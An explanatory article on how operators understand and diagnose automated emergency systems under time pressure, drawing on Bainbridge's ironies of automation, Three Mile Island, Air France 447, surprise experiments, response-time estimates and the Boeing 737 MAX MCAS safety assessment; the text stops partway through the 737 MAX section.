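# How operators understand automated emergency systems, and how they diagnose them under time pressure

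## What automated emergency systems do and what their operators must work out

An automated emergency system is equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it without waiting for a person. Engineers build these systems for emergencies that develop faster than people can respond, and for those where everyone already agrees on the first response. Power reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have had them for decades, and many new cars have at least one. People usually stay in charge. They set the system's goals, watch it and step in when they think they need to, which engineers call supervisory control.

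A reactor's emergency cooling is the classic example. In a pressurized water reactor, water carries heat away from the core, and high pressure keeps that water from boiling. If a pipe breaks or a valve leaks, the pressure falls. When it drops below a set value, the emergency core cooling system automatically starts pumps that force more water into the reactor. The operators must then manage a plant in an unusual state, with rarely used pumps running, and they may have hours of work ahead of them.

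Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic trim system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which turned the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings activated it before two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. It was arguably a handling aid rather than an emergency system, since Boeing designed it to bring the aircraft's handling into line with certification rules. The distinction hardly mattered to the pilots, because either way the trim wheel was turning without their input.

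Automatic emergency braking in a car uses radar, a camera or both to find an obstacle ahead, estimates the time to impact, and applies the brakes if the driver has not. This takes a few seconds, and the driver does most of the diagnosis afterwards, working out whether anything was there and whether it is safe to drive on.

### Written rules and learned ones

The reactor's cooling and the aircraft's trim are deterministic systems. They follow fixed, written rules, so the same inputs and internal state always produce the same action. Operators can learn these rules, and if they know the reading and the threshold, they can predict what the equipment will do. In an AI-based system, the part that senses, diagnoses or chooses the action is trained on data. Emergency braking exists in both forms. A simple radar system that brakes at a fixed time to impact is entirely deterministic. Another car may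 detect pedestrians with a neural network trained on labelled images, then apply the same written braking rule to whatever the network detects. That car counts as AI-based here because a learned step determines whether the braking rule is applied.

Like a system of written rules, a trained network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same output for the same input. But nobody can write down, in a form that a driver could learn, which images the network will classify as a pedestrian, and two scenes that look alike to a person may produce different results. The operator therefore can't predict the network's action from a rule. Written rules don't guarantee good behaviour either. If a rule is wrong, or a broken sensor feeds it bad data, the equipment will consistently do the wrong thing.

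### Four questions

After an automated emergency system acts, its operator has to work out what has failed, what the system has done about it, whether that response is right, and what is left for a person to do.

In a control room, these questions are hard to answer separately because the automation's action changes the readings the operator needs to find the fault. When emergency pumps are adding water to a reactor, a rising water-level reading may mean that the leak is small, that the pumps are outpacing a larger one, or that the gauge no longer measures what it normally does. Judging whether the action is right carries the most risk, because a crew can either leave a spurious activation running (an emergency action that started when no emergency called for it) or override (stop, block or reverse) an automatic action that is saving the plant. Even a correct automatic action seldom resolves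 the whole problem. Pumps replace lost water, but someone still has to find the leak and close it.

An operator needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, set these out as three levels. *Situational Awareness*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, describes her framework as the most widely adopted. At level 1, perception, a pilot reads altitude and heading, or a plant operator watches temperatures on a panel. At level 2, comprehension, the operator combines those cues to understand the present situation. At level 3, projection, the operator predicts what will happen in the near future if nobody acts. Each level depends on the ones below it, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next, so a crew can read every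 gauge correctly and still misunderstand the situation.

An operator's mental model is their idea of how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do. They also rely heavily on it to work out what is happening from the readings.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. The 737 MAX software worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so the same sensor reading could move the stabilizer in one configuration and do nothing in another.

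An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what rules it follows.

### Bainbridge's argument

Operators are badly placed to answer the four questions, partly because of automation itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem. It covers mainly process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

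Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought about how to support them. In practice, the operator now has to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. She argues that automation removes the conditions under which people become good at monitoring or taking over.

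Manual control depends on physical skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A good operator who has spent a long time watching automation may therefore have become a poor one. If the readings swing after that operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the control was clumsy. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process at takeover, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

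Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that anyone would retain classroom theory without practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Diagnosis also depends on knowing the plant's current state. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator suddenly called on by an alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

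Bainbridge argues that monitoring, which looks like the easier task, is close to impossible. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. When a computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is past controlling, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

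Her last irony concerns money. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment, and much of her paper is inference from other people's studies of manual control and attention. Her argument is weaker for plants with frequent alarms because, as she grants, their operators get plenty of practice. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it cost, and did not conclude that designers should automate less in an emergency. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to training, procedures and design, the other main tools of human factors engineering, arguing that these can also worsen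 the problem they are meant to reduce.

In Bainbridge's account of ordinary control systems, the operator takes over because the automation has reached its limit or broken down. The operator of an emergency system may instead have to recognize that the automation is working properly and leave it alone, which the crew at Three Mile Island failed to do.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down on a Wednesday morning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The clock times and alarm counts that follow come from the President's Commission on the accident, often called the Kemeny Commission after its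 chairman, John Kemeny.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent of full power, a pump stopped in the system that fed water to the steam generators, which take heat out of the reactor's water. Within two seconds the turbine and the electric generator had shut down automatically. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded into the pressurizer, a tank of water with a cushion of steam at the top that controls the system's pressure. At 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pump stopped, the control rods dropped and stopped the nuclear reaction, though radioactive decay went on heating the core at about 6 per cent of the earlier rate. Up to this point the shutdown was ordinary, and the operators had not needed to do anything.

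At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power meant to hold it open, so it went out when the valve was commanded to close, even though the valve stayed open. The reactor's cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

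One second later an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps, the backup supply for the steam generators, had started automatically. A closed valve on each of the two lines was blocking the water, but he did not notice. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the Commission never learned why he missed the other. He knew the automation had started the pumps but wrongly believed that water was reaching the steam generators. Someone discovered the closed valves eight minutes into the accident. The Commission judged that the delay added to the confusion but did not otherwise significantly affect the outcome.

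Two minutes in, with the pressure dropping sharply, the emergency core cooling system started two large pumps and began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the correct response to a leak that nobody in the room knew about. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

His reason was the pressurizer level, which was rising fast. In normal operation the reactor vessel and its pipes are full and the only free water surface is in the pressurizer, so a high level there means that the system has plenty of water. The vessel had no water-level gauge because, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains, it was always full in normal operation and seemed not to need one. Operators had also learned to fear a "solid" system, which has no steam cushion left, so pressure is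 hard to control and equipment may break. Frederick told the Commission that he believed the injection was excessive and that the system would soon go solid.

With the valve at the top of the pressurizer open, the water level there no longer indicated how much water was in the reactor system. Steam escaped through the valve, and water moved up into the pressurizer to replace it. As the pressure fell further, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the bubbles pushed more water up. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. Within days, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reached the preliminary view that this reading had apparently led the operators to stop the injection too early. In Endsley's terms, their perception was accurate, since the gauge correctly showed the level in the pressurizer. Their comprehension failed because they relied on a mental model that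 was correct in normal operation but not with the valve open.

There was evidence against that picture. Pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which the Commission thought should have alerted the crew to a loss of coolant. The drain pipe behind the relief valve reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200 as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's first, proper opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, but more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident. The crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them ran more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed.

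Shortly after five o'clock, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. To protect the pumps, the crew turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. That ended the forced flow through the core, which later became uncovered and overheated. At 6:22 the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind the stuck one. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this. Almost another hour passed before anyone restarted high-pressure injection, because the crew still did not know how much water was missing.

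The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the injection running. It described a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures rather than simply calling the accident operator error, and it called the operators' training deficient. It also pointed to a similar event in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection in much the same way. That reactor was at 9 per cent power, the crew closed the leak after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. Since crews at both plants made the same mistake, the cause probably lies in what they had learned and what they could see.

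In written answers after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed four automatic starts of Unit 2's emergency cooling in 1978. It judged all four valid, meaning that the plant's condition called for injection, but only the start on 29 March came from an actual loss of coolant. Two followed overcooling and one followed a drop in pressure. An operator who reasoned from that record would not have taken an injection start as a sure sign of a leak. Two days after the 1978 loss of coolant, the regulator's regional office asked headquarters to review the relief valve's control system because the valve had failed open. Headquarters replied in May that the plant's safety analysis already covered such a failure and that further review was not warranted.

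Seventeen days after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) ordered the owners of reactors built by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, to instruct operators not to override automatic safety equipment unless letting it run would make the plant unsafe. Operators were also not to act on a single reading when others could confirm it. Once low pressure had started high-pressure injection, they had to keep it running until either the low-pressure pumps had delivered a steady flow for 20 minutes, or injection had run for 20 minutes and the reactor's water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure.

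In the same bulletin, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered the owners of some Westinghouse plants to alter their equipment so that low pressure alone would start injection automatically. Until then, injection had started automatically only when pressure and pressurizer level were both low. The designers had relied on the same belief that misled Frederick, that a reactor short of water will show a low level in the pressurizer. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, where the level rises, requiring both signals could have kept the pumps off.

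## Anticipating how operators will diagnose under time pressure

The operator who cut back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island recognised a familiar danger in one reading and acted on it within minutes. Diagnosing this way usually works. To predict where it will fail, a designer has to know how experienced people diagnose correctly.

### Recognising a familiar situation

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the American psychologist Gary Klein found that commanders of fire crews relied mostly on recognition. In over 80 per cent of cases, the commander used experience to identify the situation as a typical kind, then took the action typical for that kind. Klein found little sign that commanders listed the possible explanations, weighed the evidence for each and chose the best. There was evidence that a commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12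 per cent of cases. Klein built his recognition-primed decision model on these findings.

According to the model, recognising a situation has four by-products: expectancies, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions (Tissington, 2004, *Command decisions*). For example, a reactor crew that recognises a leaking pipe expects the pressure to keep falling, aims to keep the core covered, watches the pressure and water level, and makes sure the pumps are running.

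The operator notices a pattern, settles on one explanation, looks for the evidence it predicts, and acts. This is fast because the operator never has to compare rival explanations. But the search for evidence has a built-in weakness, because the explanation determines which readings the operator checks. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, told an audience of firefighters that the model can help explain bad decisions as well as good ones.

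Klein's percentages measure how commanders decided, not how often they were right. A control room also differs from a fire because the operator looks at instruments, while a fire commander can look at the building. Once the automation has acted, the pattern of instrument readings may match a different event from the one in the plant.

The 2012 report on Air France flight 447 by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, uses a related account of diagnosis. In this account, people act on their own picture of the situation, and how quickly they respond to an anomaly depends on how often they have met it. With enough practice, a very specific signal triggers a response without any real interpretation. Applying a rule is slower, because the operator must first recognise that the rule applies. Reasoning from general knowledge is slowest, and may require the operator to replace their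 picture of the situation while the emergency continues.

### What pressure does to each step

Time pressure first affects what operators notice. The BEA's review of research on warning sounds found that people may ignore warnings that are rare, harsh or unreliable, particularly under a heavy workload. People tend to trust their eyes when what they see conflicts with what they hear. Designers therefore cannot assume that operators will factor a loud alarm into their diagnosis.

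Another weakness is that operators can keep their first explanation despite a good deal of contrary evidence. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied people at work in risky, fast-changing systems, called this fixation, meaning a failure to revise an assessment as the situation changes. It can happen without stubbornness, because contrary evidence usually comes one reading at a time and the operator can often find a reasonable excuse for each reading, as the supervisor at Three Mile Island did for the hot drain pipe. The excuses look implausible only when someone considers them together, and a busy crew rarely has a person free to do that.

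Changing one's mind also takes effort. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes an explanation as a "frame", a structure of linked knowledge and procedures that a person uses to interpret new information. When the information stops fitting, the person may have to switch frames, and stress makes that harder. An operator who gives up the first explanation may end up confused or adopt another that is also wrong.

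Startle and surprise can delay diagnosis. Startle is a mainly physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. An operator can be surprised by a slowly developing fault without being startled, or startled by a loud alarm they expected. According to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, either reaction can lead a pilot to abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

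Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* by presenting airline pilots with abnormal events, first as they appear in training and then in unexpected ways. Landman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that surprised pilots respond later and have substantial difficulty applying learned procedures. They also point out that Casner's team did not report a manipulation check to confirm that the unexpected events surprised the pilots.

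Landman and colleagues included such a check in their own experiment. They put 20 airline pilots in a moving flight simulator, briefed them on recovering from a stall and let them practise. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, and the researchers varied the order. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up.

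The researchers told the pilot that the anticipated stall would come as the aircraft crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they falsely told him that the session had moved on to illusions of balance, and just as the stall began they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 when they expected the stall.

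Pilots took 4.12 seconds to make their first significant control input when the stall surprised them, compared with 2.02 seconds when they expected it. Sixteen of the 20 began the expected recovery correctly, by lowering the nose before anything else, but only six did so when surprised. No pilot met more of the four scoring criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall.

A pilot could fail the nose-down criterion by making a strong roll or rudder input at about the same moment, so the 14 who failed it did not necessarily pull the nose up. Part of the two-second delay must come from the sickness scale, which had the pilots looking away from their instruments. Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height, and the average loss rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. Even when they expected the stall, half the pilots failed the criterion for lowering the nose promptly and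 firmly enough. The researchers could not rule out that fuller training would have protected the pilots from surprise.

The experiment does establish that people who had practised a recovery minutes earlier, and could do it on request, often did the steps in the wrong order when they thought they were doing something else. Their task was also easier than the one most operators face, because the stall was the only fault and they did not have to choose among procedures.

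### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A little after 02:00 Universal Time, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots cruising at 35,000 feet in the dark, in a region of tropical storms. The less experienced copilot was flying from the right-hand seat. The other monitored the flight, a role airlines call "pilot not flying".

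At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, so they returned control to the pilots.

They also changed the control law, the rules the computers use to translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the A330's computers keep the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls. The alternate law that took over lacked this protection, so pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft.

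The fault itself was modest. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required pilots to set a known nose angle and engine power and keep the aircraft level while they identified the bad readings. In this first episode, no display showed a wrong speed for much more than a minute.

The pilot flying took the controls, corrected a roll and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. At 2:10:16, 11 seconds after the disconnection, the pilot not flying said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law. He had identified the real fault, but neither pilot ever called for the procedure for it.

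The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but the pilot flying lowered the nose too little to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected maximum power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, then fell with its nose still high. The captain came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall.

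Most of what the crew saw and heard fitted some other explanation. In the table, "flight director" means a pair of guidance bars on the pilot's main display that indicate where to point the nose, and "buffet" means shaking from disturbed airflow over the wing.

| What the crew saw, heard or felt | Explanation it could support | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for autopilot disconnection | Something has failed and a pilot must fly by hand | The measured airspeeds disagreed |
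| Failure messages that gave a maximum speed but no minimum | Several faults at once, with excessive speed as the main danger | A single fault, the loss of airspeed readings |
| Short stall warnings just after the disconnection | A false alarm | The wing had briefly passed the warning threshold |
| Buffet and the noise of the airflow | The aircraft is flying too fast | The aircraft was close to a stall, the only condition in which an A330 buffets |
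| Flight director bars that came back and pointed up | Raising the nose is correct | The bars had returned in a mode that commanded a climb |
| A stall warning that stopped, then returned when the nose went down | Lowering the nose makes things worse | The warning had lost its input and then regained it |

The last row comes from a design rule. The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the measured speed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle measurements as invalid and the warning stops. Flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below that limit, so the warning stopped while the wing was at more than 40 degrees to the airflow. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the speed and angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning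 stopped again.

He seems to have believed, in turn or perhaps together, that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast. Maximum power fits the stall warning. But he had reduced power just before that warning began, and later he set the engines to idle, tried to extend the speed brakes and said he had the impression of speed. These all fit an aircraft flying too fast. The BEA thought he had combined opposing responses to the two conditions.

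The crew's attempts to diagnose the fault made the evidence less reliable. Suspecting a faulty source, the pilot not flying switched the right-hand display to another air data computer. The original reading was about to recover, so the switch left a false speed on his colleague's display for longer. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The alert was correct, because the aircraft was leaving its assigned altitude, but its noise may have masked the more urgent stall warning.

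The captain joined his two colleagues without knowing what had happened in the preceding minute and a half, and the stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. They told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. To diagnose the stall, he would have needed them to tell him the sequence of events, but there was hardly time to ask.

### Was it pilot error?

The case for calling the accident pilot error is serious. The engines and control surfaces did what the pilots commanded. The BEA called the early nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive. The altimeters showed the climb, and the pilot not flying read them correctly. The stall warning was never false, because the wing was past the threshold each time the warning sounded.

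To assess whether another crew would have acted as the crew of flight 447 did, the BEA examined 17 other events in which crews lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the unreliable airspeed procedure. They noticed the stall warning but found it surprising, and many thought it was inconsistent with the situation. The crew of flight 447 behaved similarly on both points.

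Pilots also had grounds for these beliefs. Air France had received nine reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of them mentioned the stall warning. In November 2008 the airline sent its pilots a note about the first six events. According to the note, the crews had felt no sign of an approaching stall despite the warning. A pilot could easily have concluded that a stall warning is a normal side effect of losing the airspeed readings. Airbus had told the airline that the memorized emergency actions applied only when safety was compromised, and it did not consider safety compromised in cruise. It still recommended the longer written procedure, but no cockpit message named the fault that the procedure was for.

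The comparison is less favorable to the crew when it comes to the climb. During the earlier Air France events, the nose stayed between 3 degrees below the horizon and 7 degrees above it, whereas on flight 447 it rose past 10 degrees within seconds. The BEA could explain the first pull by startle, a small loss of height and the pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling and offered only possibilities, including his earlier wish to climb above the cloud.

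The timing of the misleading cues also limits how far they excuse the pilots. The flight director bars reappeared with a climb command only four seconds before the long stall warning, when the aircraft had already been climbing for more than half a minute. The stall warning fell silent, probably the best-known detail of the accident, later still, when in the BEA's judgement it was doubtless too late to recover. The silence did not cause the stall, though it may have reinforced the pilots' confusion.

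"Pilot error" is therefore a fair description of the sustained climb, though it does not explain it, but a poor one of the failure to diagnose, because other crews partly shared that failure and the displays and the airline's own information encouraged it. Both judgements are somewhat uncertain. The recorders did not store the right-hand speed display or the position of the flight director bars, so any account of what the pilot flying saw and believed is partly reconstruction. The comparison with other crews also depends heavily on what those crews chose to report, and after the accident Air France found six more events in its flight data that nobody had reported as loss of airspeed.

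### Predicting the first explanation

A designer can ask the BEA's question about another crew before an accident happens. If people diagnose by recognition, it makes sense to start with the order in which they will receive the evidence. For each automatic action, the designer writes down what the operator will see and hear in the first minute, then asks which familiar event begins the same way. That event is likely to be the operator's first explanation, even when later readings contradict it.

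The BEA set out conditions that give a crew a good chance of responding as intended, and the list can be checked against them. The signs of the problem must be credible and strong enough to interrupt what the crew is doing. The crew must be able to identify the anomaly quickly enough to start any memorized actions or find the right procedure. They must have rehearsed those actions until noticing the anomaly is enough to trigger them. Nothing else on the panel should suggest a different action. On flight 447, the disconnection alarm was strong, but it signalled a consequence of the fault, and the pilots had to find the cause themselves.

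Flight 447 suggests that the designer should also check how the operator's first action will affect alarms and readings. If a mistaken action silences an alarm or moves a reading towards normal, the operator will take this as confirmation that the action was right. The designer should also consider the crew as a group. A literature review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the mental work of reactor operators into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork, and identifies causes of failure for each. Both copilots of flight 447 noticed the loss of airspeed, but neither clearly told the other what he was trying to do about it.

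Nuclear engineers make such predictions formally through human reliability analysis (HRA). An analyst estimates how likely a crew is to fail at a defined task, such as isolating a leak. *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, compared HRA predictions with how real crews handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture at Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators took part in late 2006. Each crew faced a straightforward version of the rupture and a harder one that masked some of the usual indications.

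According to the NRC, several teams of analysts used different methods to assess the same predefined actions, including nine for the tube rupture. Researchers at Halden collected and interpreted data on the crews' performance, and an independent group of experts compared it with each team's analysis. The comparison can show whether a method predicts the difficulties that crews actually meet.

A tube rupture shows why masking matters. The tubes carry hot reactor water past the water that boils into steam for the turbine. When one breaks, slightly radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and a radiation alarm there points almost directly to the fault. Without that alarm, the crew has to diagnose the rupture from pressures and water levels, which change for many other reasons. An analyst who considers only the fault will expect the rupture to be equally easy to diagnose with or without the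 alarm.

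## Working out how much time operators will have

A crew may recognise a masked tube rupture too late. Anyone who designs or reviews an emergency system therefore has to estimate how much time operators will need and how much they will have.

### The basic test

Time required is how long operators need to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. Time available is how long they have before it is too late to prevent harm. It is usually shorter than it looks, because the plant takes time to respond even to the right action. Water has to refill a vessel, and a diving aircraft needs height to pull out. If the clock starts at the first sign of trouble and runs until the harm itself, the design passes when

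time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + plant response ≤ time until harm

Suppose that a vessel will overheat ten minutes after an alarm, and that cooling takes four minutes to work once someone opens a valve. The crew has six minutes to open the valve. An analyst who assumed they had ten could approve a design that gives them too little time.

The time available should be counted from when operators could realistically first notice a problem. That may be long after the fault began if automatic control has been hiding it, as Bainbridge warned it can.

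The automation also changes the time until harm. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling would have protected the core for as long as the crew left it running, giving them much longer to diagnose the problem. On the Boeing 737 MAX, automation acting on a false reading created the emergency and then kept making it worse. The test is worth applying at least twice, once with the automation working properly and once with it acting on bad data.

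### Why one response time is not enough

Some crews respond faster than others, and the same crew is quicker on some days than on others. A distribution of response times includes this variation, which a single time leaves out, and gives the share of crews who will still be working on the problem when time runs out.

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for response times because it has no negative values and a long tail of slow ones. It needs only a median *m*, which half the crews beat, and a spread *σ*, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. The share of crews who take longer than a limit *t* is

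P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, found in any statistics table or spreadsheet.

With illustrative values of 8 seconds for the median response time and 0.6 for the spread, about two-thirds of crews respond in 4.4 to 14.6 seconds. If the limit is 4 seconds, ln(4/8)/0.6 is −1.16, and about 88 per cent of crews respond too late. If the limit is 30 seconds, ln(30/8)/0.6 is 2.20, and about 1.4 per cent respond too late.

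| Time limit | Crews who miss it |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 88% |
| 8 seconds | 50% |
| 15 seconds | 15% |
| 20 seconds | 6.3% |
| 30 seconds | 1.4% |

The average response in this example is 9.6 seconds, but if a designer allowed 10, more than a third of the crews would respond too late. Small changes to the assumptions also greatly change the share of crews who respond too late. If the aircraft needs 10 of the 30 seconds to recover, the crew has 20, and that share rises from 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. If the spread is 0.9 instead of 0.6, about 7 per cent miss the 30-second limit, although the median crew is no slower. Whether even 1.4 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the event will happen and what happens to the crews who respond too late.

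On this curve, every crew eventually finds the answer, but real crews may settle on a wrong explanation and never abandon it. If 10 per cent of crews never find the answer and the rest follow the curve, about 11 per cent miss the 30-second limit. Doubling the limit to 60 seconds only reduces that to 10 per cent. Extra time helps slow crews but does little for mistaken crews, who need better information.

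*Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the US aviation regulator by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), describes a 2015 experiment by Dehais and colleagues. Air traffic control told pilots in a simulator to speed up while descending at a minimum rate, but the automation levelled the aircraft off to prevent excessive speed. Seven of the 16 pilots worked out what had happened and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. The other nine did not, so the average leaves out more than half the pilots. When the researchers added cues that pointed out the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, every pilot responded appropriately, and responses were faster.

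The pilots came from a French aerospace engineering school and had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automated functions, so the proportions may not hold for airline crews. Other times in the review also vary widely.

| Situation | Response time | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that demands immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds | Simulator studies on one aircraft |
| A collision-avoidance command to climb or descend | 1 to 7 seconds | An early simulator study |
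| The same kind of command after a 40-second warning | Under 2 seconds | A later study in which pilots received several commands |
| An unexpected level-off by the automation | 18 seconds on average | Only the 7 of 16 pilots who solved it |
| A bird strike that cripples both engines | 35 seconds | An assumption for simulations of the 2009 Hudson River ditching |

Pilots spend more than half of the 8 to 11 seconds deciding what to do. They need two or three seconds to detect the message, five or six to decide, and one or two to start acting. A collision-avoidance command specifies which way to go, so the pilot has little left to decide, which probably explains much of the difference in response time.

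Cardosi and colleagues warn against applying any such figure to another task or group of pilots. They also regard simulator performance as the best case, since fatigue, workload and other factors can slow a crew in service. Designers can use the published times to check whether an assumed response time is plausible, but they still have to measure how long operators take to respond to the particular failure.

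### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing had assumed pilots would do with what the pilots on these flights did.

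Boeing had added the automatic trim system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. In the original design, when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to make MCAS start moving the stabilizer to lower the nose.

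Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the angle reading was still high after they had used the switches, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement 5 seconds later. A working sensor's reading would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to where it had been, but if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) lists these repeated commands as a safety issue separate from the reliance on one sensor.

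Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might act when it should not. Manufacturers grade such failures by severity in a functional hazard assessment, and the grade determines how strict the requirements on equipment, procedures and training will be. In grading this one, Boeing used four assumptions about pilots, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
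- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to reduce the increased control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

On this basis Boeing graded the failure "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure had to be rare, but it might only reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, remove a backup or add to their workload. The reasoning was partly circular. Boeing graded the failure as less severe because it assumed the crew would respond promptly and correctly, and the lower grade meant the design needed less protection against a late or wrong response.

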